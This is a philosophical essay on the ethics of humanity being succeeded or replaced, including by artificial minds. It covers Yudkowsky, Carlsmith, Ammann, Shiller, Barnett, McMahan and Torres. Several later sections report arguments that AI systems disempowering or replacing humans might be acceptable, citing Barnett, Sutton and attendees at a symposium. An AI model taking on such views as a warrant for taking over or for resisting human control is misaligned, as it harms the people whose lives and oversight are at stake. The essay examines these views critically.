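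Yudkowsky proposed that the wishes we would have if we were far wiser should count more toward forbidding things than toward requiring them. Suppose our unimaginably wise future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. This is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Under this rule, our wiser selves could veto a replacement for humanity much more easily than they could order one. Within two days of writing this, he had come to think that such rules were better suited to running a society than to the initial dynamic, because they could make a bad starting point too hard to replace.

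In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the task as combining "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when their principles and their judgements about particular cases no longer conflict. The same person might have several possible equilibria.

### Reflection with more than one ending

Joe Carlsmith was attracted to the view that what has value for you is whatever an ideal version of you would value, but he came to doubt that this gives a single authoritative answer. He imagines a version of himself with all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which it describes as a bit like happiness, perhaps a bit like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. It tells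 the present Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

If the giant's values are by definition the right ones for Carlsmith, he should give up the puppies. But he may reasonably wonder whether the giant is a wiser version of himself or an alien that happened to start out as him.

To settle this, we would need to know which ways of improving a person count as reflection and which merely change him. One proposal, to give him all the facts and see what he wants, falls short because facts alone don't resolve a conflict between two things he values for their own sake, and his conclusions may depend on which books he reads first. Carlsmith also considers a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can't tell from the facts alone whether reading it would enlighten or corrupt him.

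Another proposal is to let him choose his own method of reflection. But he may be undecided about methods too, or he may choose a foolish one that locks in his present mistakes. Saying that he should use the method he would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Many methods would also lead whoever used them to approve of them afterward. A process that turned him into a paperclip maximizer could easily leave him grateful for it.

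Reflection is still useful. Suppose the same person could reflect in a hundred different sensible ways. They might reject a future full of paperclips in all hundred cases, welcome kind and curious robots in ninety-five, and welcome the mirrored machines in fifty. We could then treat the question of the paperclips as settled and that of the robots as nearly settled. There would be nothing further to discover about the mirrored machines, and somebody would have to choose. Carlsmith suggests treating our possible selves as advisers, whom we may trust to different degrees, while accepting that the decision is ours.

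Yudkowsky saw in 2004 that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each of them best by its own standard. This didn't worry him much, so long as each was a nice place to live. That is sensible if they are all nice, but judging whether they are requires a standard other than each end point's own.

### Changes that people can examine and resist

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, begins with actual changes of mind rather than ideal ones. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that designers of AI must avoid both changing people's values illegitimately and preventing legitimate changes. She uses *legitimacy* to describe how a change happens. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government can come to power legitimately and still govern badly.

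Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one video after another because a recommendation system keeps offering them, and is obsessed within weeks.

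All three end up loving jazz, and there is nothing wrong with that value. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned back at any point. She thinks Elsa's isn't, because the cult deliberately exploited weaknesses in Elsa's psychology, even if Elsa went to the first meeting freely. Finley's case is somewhere in between. Nobody coerced them, but they hadn't set out to learn anything, and the company that built the system wanted their attention more than their improvement. Ammann claims in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how people's values change, so cases like Finley's may soon be much more common.

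The error of preventing legitimate change is easier to overlook. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes what happens when people replace a rich value with a simple measure of it. A school that starts ranking pupils by grades will gradually stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, which grades don't capture, so it will have fewer chances to find out that its measure was wrong. A civilisation could do the same by writing down a list of acceptable traits and building its successors to satisfy it. Even if the list were rather good, there might be nobody left who could see what it omitted.

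One reader objected that some acceptable changes can't be interrupted. If you are crossing a hanging bridge, stopping in the middle may be the most dangerous thing you can do. You and your wiser self might both approve of such a change in advance. Ammann was sympathetic to this objection, but answered that we don't know what our wiser selves would approve of, or even whether each of us has only one. She accepts that her standard can mean giving up a good outcome. She wouldn't press a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful unless it somehow left them in charge of their own change.

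Some people would press the button. They could argue that thousands of people will die in wars this year, and that the dead can't direct how their values change either. The disagreement is about how much good we should give up for a legitimate process, and the definition of legitimacy can't settle that.

### Consent and force

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander thinks we should fight off alien invaders. The invaders would do well on most tests of a successor's features, but they plainly lack our permission. The example is a good argument that a successor must not take over by killing people who want to live.

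It doesn't show that a takeover without force is always acceptable. In Alexander's own optimistic story about robots and cyborgs, humans may die out because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships". Nobody in this story uses force. Each person makes a private choice, and after a few generations there are no people left. They consented to their own choices but not to the end of humanity, which they might all have voted against if somebody had asked.

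Consent also means little if the consequences of refusing are too severe. Suppose employers hire only people who have had their brains modified, and everyone else goes hungry. A worker who signs the consent form has agreed in a sense, but her signature is weak evidence that she wants the kind of future modified people will make.

Another problem is deciding who has to agree. If everyone must, one person can block a change that all the others want. If a majority is enough, the minority may be replaced against its will, which is what was wrong with the alien invasion. Many changes avoid this dilemma because people can make them separately. For example, one family can upload itself while its neighbours stay as they are. Handing over control of the whole planet doesn't avoid it, because that affects everyone.

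Alexander says that making a successor species we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as coming to trust it with decisions about humanity's fate. If he is right, people who try to build acceptable successors will also gather some of the evidence that others would need to give informed consent.

### Choosing who to become

Philosophers have studied a smaller version of the problem, in which one person has to decide whether to become someone with different values.

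L. A. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted tell you that it's marvellous and that you can't understand it until you try. Paul calls such a change a *transformative experience*, because it teaches you something you couldn't have learned otherwise and also alters what you care about. You can't decide by imagining a vampire's life, since you don't know what it is like. Your friends' enthusiasm isn't much help, since they now have vampires' values. You might refuse because of your present values, even though you might be delighted with the change once your values had changed too. Paul suggests that you can still choose reasonably if you accept because you want to discover who you would become.

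In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how people can give themselves new values. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, you are only working out what your old values implied. If they aren't, you change, but the change isn't your own doing. Callard adapts this dilemma from Galen Strawson. Her solution is that the dependence between old and new values can be teleological, or directed at a goal. Ammann's Daniel, whose story draws heavily on Callard, doesn't love jazz when he starts listening, but he has a faint idea of something worth loving. His effort makes sense because of the listener he is trying to become. Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration*.

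In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He might care more about remaining child-free now, but more about being a parent once he became one. His answer is to treat himself as a group of selves with different values and to decide on the group's behalf.

Such a group could decide by averaging its members' scores. Suppose a man now gives a child-free life 8 out of 10 and parenthood 5, but as a parent he would give a child-free life 2 and parenthood 9. If the scores are comparable and both selves count equally, parenthood wins by an average of 7 to 5. If his present self counts three times as much, the child-free life wins by 6.5 to 6. The method makes the disagreement between the selves explicit, but he still has to decide how much each of them counts.

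### From one life to many generations

Paul's difficulty is worse across generations. A vampire can remember being human, but a distant successor will never have been one of us, so nobody will be able to compare the two lives from experience. Paul's solution also fails, because we can't hand over the future to discover who we would become if we won't be there to find out.

Callard's account of aspiration extends fairly well from individuals to generations. A mother who never learned to read may send her daughter to school because she dimly senses that there is something good in books, and the daughter finishes what her mother began. A civilisation could aspire in this way for centuries, with each generation understanding a little more of something its parents had only half understood. But the daughter must take up the project for herself, and she must be able to give it up if books disappoint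 her. If engineers built a mind that loved reading from the start, the mind might be very happy, but neither it nor the engineers would have aspired to anything.

Pettigrew's method runs into trouble because our choice determines who gets to vote. Suppose ten billion people are considering whether to make way for a trillion new beings who would love their own way of life. If everyone counts equally, the newcomers outnumber us by a hundred to one. But if we instead created a trillion beings who love paperclips, they would outvote us by the same margin. Any successors can outvote us if we make enough of them and build them to be satisfied, so their approval can't give us permission to create them. Their welfare still matters, and if we knew they would be miserable, we would have a strong reason not to go ahead.

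Consent fails for the simpler reason that nobody agrees to be born, or to how others raise them in their first years. Asking what a baby would want on reflection doesn't solve this. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the aim of becoming an adult human. That aim comes from the baby's genes and parents. If we extrapolated only the baby's own wishes, we might get a strange sort of super-infant.

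We usually judge an upbringing by whether it leaves the child able to question it. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi defends a related right to find out for ourselves what kind of people we will become when we make a transformative choice. A generation that permanently fixed its descendants' values would deny them anything like this right, however carefully it chose those values. So Ammann's condition that people must be able to change course works better across generations than consent does, because it requires nothing of people who don't exist yet but protects them once they do.

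### One destination, four routes

Imagine an island whose ten thousand inhabitants care about rank more than almost anything else. Three hundred years later, everyone there is curious, gentle and fond of music, and nobody cares about rank. The island could have reached this state by any of four routes.

*Argument.* Some islanders complain that rivalry is making everyone miserable, and others disagree. A few families try living without titles, and some of them go back to using them. Over many generations the critics persuade the rest.

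*Manipulation.* A council secretly puts a drug in the water that makes people believe whatever they hear, then broadcasts speeches praising gentleness.

*Selection.* The people who care most about rank work such long hours that they have few children. Nobody plans the result, and nobody notices it for a long time.

*Design.* The islanders stop having children. They build artificial minds that are curious, gentle and fond of music from the first day, and leave them the island.

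The final values are the same in all four cases, so tests of what successors value will give the same result for each. Endorsement on reflection may also fail to distinguish them. If the original islanders would, on reflection, approve of a gentle island without rank, they would approve of the outcome of every route. To separate the routes, we have to ask the islanders about how the change happens as well as its outcome. Endorsement on reflection therefore works partly like a feature test, except that our wiser selves choose the features.

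Ammann's conditions allow change through argument but rule out change through manipulation. Selection is harder to judge, because nobody bypassed the islanders' judgement, but it also played no part in the result. The islanders had some chance to change course only if they knew about the birth rates and could have shortened the working day.

With design, no individual's values changed, because the old islanders cared about rank until they died and the new minds never did. As Carlsmith's example of Sally and Bill suggested, creating one mind instead of another doesn't brainwash either of them, so the complaint against the council doesn't apply. We should ask instead whether each islander freely chose to have no children, whether they understood that they would be the last, and whether the new minds can question the values their makers gave them.

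So some ways of reaching an outcome can be unacceptable even when the outcome is equally good. The council wronged the islanders even if it made their great-grandchildren happier. But the great-grandchildren did nothing wrong, and it would be absurd to treat their lives as worth less because of what the council did. Much of the world's population lives where it does partly because of a past conquest, and we don't conclude that the children born there are unacceptable. We can use process tests to decide which changes we may bring about or allow, but they are much less useful for judging the beings who already exist as a result.

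How a population's values changed is also evidence of whether the new values are good. I stipulated that the island ended up with good values, but in real life we would have to find out. If a population changed its mind through long and open argument, we have some reason to think its new values have merit, because people had the chance to point out what was wrong with them. The drug would have worked just as well if the council had praised cruelty, so its success is no evidence that gentleness is good. If the values spread through selection, we learn only that people who held them tended to have more children. If the values were designed, their merit depends on how well the designers chose.

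How the change comes about may also have lasting effects. Islanders who have argued for three hundred years presumably still know how to argue, and they may notice if gentleness starts to turn into passivity. People who have always believed whatever they hear might hold the same values but be far worse at correcting them later.

### Approval of each step and approval of the whole

Every generation may approve of the next even though the first would have hated the last, as in the paperclip series. One fix is to require the first generation's approval for the whole series of changes, but Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have been appalled by interracial marriage. He is certain that something about any really good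 future would horrify us in the same way.

We could give the veto to our ancestors as they would be after reflection. They wouldn't necessarily insist on descendants who resembled them, since, as Carlsmith notes, our own values include pluralism, tolerance and helpfulness towards values unlike ours. But this test is open to the same slippery slope, because reflection also happens in steps. An ancestor who reflects for long enough may come to love paperclips through a series of small changes, each of which he finds agreeable, and he will then approve of the paperclip maximizer.

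Yudkowsky's measure of distance offers a partial solution. We could rely on wishes that a present-day person could come to share through education and argument, and be very wary of anything beyond that. He says he could imagine handing the world to a volition he couldn't comprehend, but would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. This limits how far the ancestor may drift before we stop listening to him. The limit is inexact, because there is no precise point at which a long education turns a person into someone else.

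### Manufactured approval

Elsa will say that the cult showed her something wonderful, but the cult itself produced her approval. Asking people whether they approve before they change is safer than asking them afterwards, though a clever manipulator can start earlier and produce that approval too.

We might test for manipulation by asking whether the method would have worked with any content. This test correctly counts the drug in the water as manipulation, but it also counts much of ordinary life. A child who grows up fond of her home town would have grown fond of a different town if her parents had lived there, and nobody calls that brainwashing. The test also misses the novel that turns people into egoists, which works only because of its content. Carlsmith concludes that the test isn't broad enough to settle the matter.

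We can still tell clear cases apart by checking whether people are free to leave, whether they can hear critics, and whether anyone has hidden the method from them. Cults generally fail at least one of these checks. A powerful successor that wanted our approval could be much harder to assess, because it might let critics speak but be far more persuasive than they are.

### A fair process with a terrible result

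Yudkowsky takes seriously his critics' question about what would happen if most people turned out not to be very nice. Suppose that after every correction, only 20% of humanity cares about fairness. The selfish 80% would protect themselves, but they might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, because the rule wouldn't harm the selfish voters. They might also vote to exclude the other 20% from future decisions.

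The critic Christian Rovner wanted some protection against this that didn't depend on a vote. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure, saying that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and that fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result once and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try another procedure, but he would allow them only about three attempts, because anyone who kept trying until they liked the result would be choosing it themselves.

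A Last Judge who rejects the result because it contains torture is applying a feature test. Yudkowsky keeps this safeguard as small as he can, but it still brings back part of what the process was meant to replace. It is hard to see how anyone could avoid this, because minds created to be tortured couldn't vote before they existed, and no improvement in how the voters treat one another would protect them.

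## From permitting replacement to requiring it

Suppose engineers could build successors that passed every proposed test. They would be conscious, kind and curious, take over only with our agreement, and stay free to question whatever we had taught them. A cosmopolitan would say that a future in their hands could be good. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, where he argues that we should let our species die out to make room for such beings.

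### Where the duty comes in

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. We will therefore be able to create beings whose lives are much better than human lives and who need fewer resources.
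4. Land, energy and materials are finite, so whatever supports human lives can't also support these better ones.
5. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we ought to make it, even when it also changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be comparatively low.
7. Therefore, once such beings are possible, we should let humanity die out and give them the resources.

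Anyone convinced by Bostrom's argument from improvement could accept the first four steps, which show at most that some artificial people would have better lives than ours. A couple can believe that the world would be better with another happy child and still feel free not to have one. Step 5, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, introduces the duty.

Shiller defends it by comparing it with the common belief that we shouldn't benefit ourselves a little if doing so harms future generations far more. His example is global warming. Our energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from the warming might not have existed without the policy that caused it. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off, yet most of us still think the policy wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.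 Shiller argues that once we accept a duty of this kind not to harm, we can't easily avoid a duty to benefit. When we choose between a population that fares better and a different one that fares worse, we don't raise or lower any particular person's well-being, so it is hard to see how a duty not to choose the worse one differs from a duty to choose the better one.

One could reply that the natural baseline is how people would live if we simply carried on. It might be wrong to fall below that baseline even if we had no duty to exceed it. Shiller answers in a note that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, there may be no good way to say what "carrying on" would lead to.

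His other argument is that most policies with large effects will help some future people and harm others, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits count for something, but they might still count for less than harms. If harms counted three times as much, a policy that did 100 units of good and 20 of harm would still be worth adopting, because 100 is more than 60. Someone who held this view could approve of new medicines and railways but see much less reason to create a population of blissful machines.

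The claim that we would lose little by dying out is also doubtful. Shiller says the last humans needn't be lonely, since they would have their artificial offspring for company. But if Samuel Scheffler is right, much of what we do now would seem less worth doing if no humans were going to come after us, and that would be a loss to people alive today. The size of that loss depends on how far artificial heirs could take the place of human ones, which Danaher and Scheffler disagree about.

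### How strong is the "should"?

Shiller leaves open whether we have an obligation to replace ourselves, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He opposes forcing the change on anyone or asking anyone to commit suicide. He also allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have natural children. If enough people did, humanity would never die out, and by Shiller's account they might have done nothing wrong.

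This is milder than the title suggests, but it still goes well beyond permitting replacement. If we were only permitted to make way for better beings, wanting to stay would be reason enough to stay. But if we have a strong moral reason to make way, people who want humanity to continue have to justify that wish, and Shiller thinks their justifications are weak.

In another note, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth with artificial creatures, because wild animals suffer so much. His Future Beneficence Principle would also apply to the artificial beings that replaced us, since nothing in it is specific to humans. Shiller imagines a lasting utopia, but if its engineers designed still happier beings a century later, its inhabitants would have the same reason to make way that we had. The replacements would stop only when further improvements became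 small or replacement became too burdensome.

He considers three objections. The first is that our imperfections may give our lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial people the most beneficial mixture of imperfections, which is unlikely to be the one we have. The second is that medicine could perfect human beings instead. He replies that building new minds would probably be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be easily repaired, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans may make the world more diverse. He thinks designed creatures could vary far more than we do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

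### Does delaying AI favour our species?

Matthew Barnett uses a related argument against people who want to slow AI down. Many effective altruists reason that a civilisation-ending catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, while a decades-long delay would lose very little by comparison. They conclude that delaying AI would be worthwhile if it made such a catastrophe even slightly less likely. This looks like a straightforward utilitarian argument, one that counts everyone's well-being equally.

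Barnett objects that if AI systems killed or disempowered us, they might go on to build a civilisation that spanned galaxies, whereas an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build one. A utilitarian shouldn't care whether a civilisation's citizens are human, so the usual argument works only if an AI civilisation would be worth much less than ours. Barnett says that people who make the argument rarely give evidence for this, and he suspects that they really care about preserving the human species as a category.

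He says it would be a disaster for the people alive today if AI systems killed them all. But if they are our main concern, he argues, we should also count those who will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. He thinks that someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI below about 15% has good personal reasons to want faster progress, and that someone who puts it above 50% has good reasons to want delay.

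His charge is fair against anyone who would reject an AI civilisation however good it was and still call their reasoning utilitarian. It is less fair against people who think value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, fears a universe without consciousness or novelty. That fear may be mistaken, but it isn't a preference for human DNA, since he would welcome a galaxy of strange, flourishing machines.

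When critics pressed Barnett, he said that an AI civilisation could turn out to be far better or far worse than ours, so we should suspend judgement. But complete ignorance about its worth would be a reason to find out more before making an irreversible choice. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. If we choose without knowing which, both options have an expected value of 1. If we can find out first, we can choose the better future, and the expected value rises to 1.5. Barnett could still reply that delay might teach us very little, and that people would die while we waited.

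### Why persons are not replaceable

Shiller tells readers who dislike his conclusion to look for a false assumption. He suggests they could question the idea that nothing of value in us would be hard to replace.

Philosophers have discussed replaceability mostly in connection with animals. Peter Singer calls a being *replaceable* if it can be permissible to kill it painlessly as long as we create another whose life will contain at least as much good as the first one had left. He thinks that animals without self-awareness and newborn infants are replaceable, but that persons are not. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, accepts something close to both conclusions but rejects Singer's arguments for them.

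Singer's case against replacing persons relied on their desire to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why a new person's equally strong desire to live couldn't make up for the one the killer had frustrated. Singer replied that creating a desire and then satisfying it achieves nothing, just as we gain nothing by making ourselves thirsty in order to drink. On this view, an unsatisfied desire counts as a negative, and satisfying it only cancels that negative.

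McMahan thinks this proves too much. We all begin life with no desires, so if satisfying the ones we acquire only cancels a debt, nobody's life is worth living as far as desires go, and it would be wrong to have children. Singer avoids this by adding that lives also contain pleasure, friendship and knowledge, which are good whether or not anybody wanted them beforehand. McMahan points out that if enough of these goods can outweigh frustrated desires, then enough happy new people can outweigh one person's desire to live, and persons are replaceable after all. But if no amount can, these goods can't outweigh the frustrated desires that every child will inevitably have, so it is again wrong to have children.

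McMahan himself holds that the strength of your present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how closely your mind now is connected with your mind then, through memories, plans and character. An adult normally has a great many such connections, while a newborn has hardly any. McMahan also believes that we have stronger reason to protect an existing individual's interest than to produce the same benefit by creating someone new. Together, these claims imply that it is wrong to kill one person to create a somewhat happier one.

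They don't make replacement wrong if the number of new people is large enough. McMahan sees this and adds a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed, which holds even when killing them would produce more good. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he expects that replacing a person will never be permissible in practice.

Artificial minds challenge this expectation more than McMahan's examples do. Suppose the reason not to kill one person is a thousand times as strong as the reason to create one happy mind. Creating more than eight trillion happy minds would then outweigh killing all eight billion of us, and some writers think a civilisation that spread through the universe could create at least 10^58. Only the constraint on killing would rule this out. Anyone who thinks constraints give way in extreme conditions has to explain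 why these conditions aren't extreme enough. McMahan could say that large numbers alone can't override a constraint on killing, but then he needs another account of when it gives way.

His argument also doesn't count against Shiller's proposal, which doesn't involve killing anybody. If people had artificial children instead of human ones, everyone now alive would still live out a normal life. The irreplaceability of persons is a reason not to kill existing people, not a reason to preserve their species. Once artificial persons existed, the same argument would apply to them, so it would be wrong to switch them off to make room for a better model.

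### Loyalty to one's kind

Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, offers a reason that does extend to the species. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't sterilise her relatives so that kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently.

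Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans matter either a great deal or very little. Human concerns matter to humans, and he thought we needed no further justification for acting on them. He imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If someone argued that the aliens were right, Williams thought the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?" The journalist Sigal Samuel makes much the same point in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), writing that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us".

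This objection is weaker against Shiller than it may seem. Even if there is no cosmic point of view, people often care about the well-being of anyone who can have it, and his argument appeals to that concern. He also attributes the loyalty to creatures' natural attachment to their own existence, and says the same sort of attachment has produced biases in favour of people's own sex and race.

Loyalty to humanity seems a respectable reason not to replace ourselves, but a poor excuse for mistreating artificial people who already exist. A mother who prefers her own child does nothing wrong by reading to him instead of to the boy next door, but she would do wrong if she stole the boy's medicine. Racism is wrong partly because it deprives people of things they are entitled to, such as a fair trial or a job. Declining to create a population of artificial people deprives nobody of anything, so the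 comparison with racism is much weaker there than it is for mistreating those who already exist.

However, we have to ask whether we still endorse an attachment after thinking about it, because a strong feeling alone doesn't justify one. One reader told Panickssery that he had an inborn urge to hurt people who opposed him and worked hard to suppress it. Most people endorse their love of their children without hesitation, but they may be less sure about their attachment to a species most of whose members they will never meet.

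Panickssery recognises that she can't expect everyone to prefer her family, but she hopes they will agree that everyone may prefer their own. That principle gives the rest of us a reason to let her have human descendants, but no reason to stop other people from having artificial ones unless those would displace hers. Shiller's argument creates that conflict because it treats the resources that sustain human families as ones that artificial people could use better.

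### Does loyalty slide too?

Our distant biological descendants will hardly be "us" either. If loyalty depends on ancestry, it weakens quickly. You contribute half of your child's ancestry, an eighth of your great-grandchild's and, if your descendants always marry outside the family, less than a thousandth of the ancestry of a descendant ten generations away. Loyalty based on resemblance may not favor biological descendants either, since people who edited their genes for a million years might resemble us less than a carefully designed machine would.

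Panickssery answers that gradual change is different. She accepts the evolution of chimpanzees into humans, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the one after. She would not accept a story in which chimpanzees bred llamas for meat until the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. She is unsure whether she would edit herself, one gene at a time, into her remote descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on every step. She grants that it might be fine to upload a family and let its descendants evolve quickly inside a computer, as long as their lives were as real as ours.

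The llama story shows that many people care about lineage as well as results. But a rule that each generation must come from the last and approve of the next would allow the paperclip series, where every parent is content with its child, because approval between adjacent generations does not limit where the series ends.

Loyalty may still be a good reason at the distances where it is strong. I can owe my sister more than my fifth cousin without knowing exactly where the difference between relatives and strangers disappears. Shiller's choice is also about the next generation, whose members would be our own children or machines built in their place, and loyalty gives us the strongest reasons about that generation. It gives us much less reason to insist on anything about who lives in the year 1,000,000.

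### Keeping what already has value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of attachment in *Rescuing Conservatism*, arguing that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. People who always want to make the exchange care about the amount of value in the world and treat particular things as mere containers for it. Cohen also described things that matter to someone because of a shared history. He had used the same pencil eraser for decades and didn't want a new one, even though it would have worked just as well.

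*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes a related claim by Scheffler about the end of humanity. Scheffler says there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If we value singing, friendship and family celebrations, we already have a reason not to let them disappear.

This reply is a good answer to Shiller's challenge to find something in us that can't be replaced. He looks for a feature that designers couldn't copy, considers naturalness, and dismisses it as an arbitrary thing to prize. Cohen doesn't need such a feature. The members of an old college could reasonably object to demolishing it even if a perfect copy, with all its features, took its place. His view also gives us a similar reason to preserve an ancient forest, and would give artificial people a reason to preserve their own civilisation,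 so it isn't a preference for humans as such.

Cohen didn't think we should always keep existing things over better replacements. His reason might be enough to justify keeping humanity if artificial lives would be only a little better than ours, but it might not be if they would be a thousand times better, and no one can say exactly where the balance changes. Shiller could also offer his small human communities as a compromise. They would keep the species alive, but a few villages couldn't sustain most of the languages, cities and traditions people value now, so a follower of Cohen would be right to think much would be lost.

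### Dying out and being gone

Torres distinguishes the process of dying out from the lasting condition in which humans no longer exist, two things people conflate when they ask whether human extinction would be bad. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, only the process matters, so extinction is bad if dying out involves suffering or early death, and not otherwise. *Further-loss views* add that humanity's absence is also bad, for example because great works remain unfinished or happy people never come to exist. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that it would be better if we were gone, though nearly all their supporters reject killing as a way to bring this about.

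Torres is one of the sharpest critics of people who want machines to succeed us, but holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. In one of the paper's examples, a superintelligent machine convinces everyone by honest argument that having children is wrong, and our species fades away over 120 years. Torres says equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection. By the same standard, they should have no objection to the replacement Shiller defends if everybody chose it freely. They can't call a voluntary and painless succession bad just because it ends our species, though they can still oppose the machines that companies might actually build, because those could kill us or take over without our consent.

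Believers in a further loss face the opposite difficulty. Many of them define "humanity" broadly enough to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. For them, Shiller's utopia wouldn't count as human extinction, and the happy people whose absence they dread would exist in another form. Someone who thinks the loss is the end of *human* singing and *human* families will disagree, so two people who both oppose human extinction may want very different things.

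Torres claimed that philosophers lack a robust framework for the subject. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replies that Torres hardly reviewed the literature, and reports 259 Google Scholar results for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework". That is weak evidence, since a paper can contain both phrases without discussing whether extinction would be bad. Vilaça is more persuasive when he objects that Torres lumps very different movements together and represents transhumanism by two texts by Bostrom.

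His best objection concerns the label "digital eugenics", which Torres applied to the robots that Vilaça had proposed with Andrea Lavazza. Lavazza and Vilaça assumed that humanity was already doomed and asked what could be saved. Creating successors for that reason is very different from ending humanity to make room for them. A person can accept Lavazza and Vilaça's plan and reject every step of Shiller's argument after the fourth.

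### What people reject

Psychologists have some evidence about how ordinary people judge extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 paper by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports several experiments with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants compared three outcomes adapted from a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was far greater because extinction also destroys the whole future.

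Most participants disagreed with him. In the basic version of one experiment, about 23% thought the step to extinction was the larger one. The share rose to about 44% when the question was about zebras, and to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. When the researchers told participants that survivors would have a very long and extremely good future, roughly three-quarters chose the step to extinction.

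At first, then, most people answer much as an equivalence theorist would, because they focus on the deaths. When fewer humans die, more of them also mind the loss of a species. The last result is harder to interpret because no version of the catastrophe left a successor behind. Those participants may have wanted *humans* to enjoy the wonderful future, or they may have wanted anyone to. The experiments show that people care about losing a good future, but they don't show whether people think artificial heirs would make up for the loss.

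To find that out, researchers would have to compare how people react to a gradual, voluntary succession by happy, conscious machines with how they react to an empty Earth and to very distant human descendants. Vox reports that most people are "definitely not okay" with replacement. This is probably true, but it is a journalist's judgement, not a survey result. People might also reject replacement because they expect it to be violent or doubt that machines can feel, and those people might still accept Shiller's peaceful version.

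### Who wants to be replaced?

The Vox article describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Daniel Faggella, whose search for a "worthy successor" gave the event its theme, told the audience that we could tie our moral hopes forever "to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He suggested that consciousness was a flame and that humanity might not be its best carrier. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and guessed that most people in the room disagreed with him.

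The guests wanted different things. Transhumanists hoped to preserve some form of humanity through longer lives, enhanced minds and eventually uploading. Others hoped for descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how people should merge with it and then to control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. That would preserve very little of humanity, since a paperclip maximizer could have learned from the same writing.

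Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Samuel concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that influential people are willing to listen to it, but some may have come out of curiosity, and Carson came to disagree. Readers can't check what most of the guests believe, because Samuel agreed to name only the keynote speakers.

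Some prominent people do speak openly. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of an essay in which Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he began by saying there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". Shiller would agree that human DNA isn't sacred, but his argument rules out wiping out humanity.

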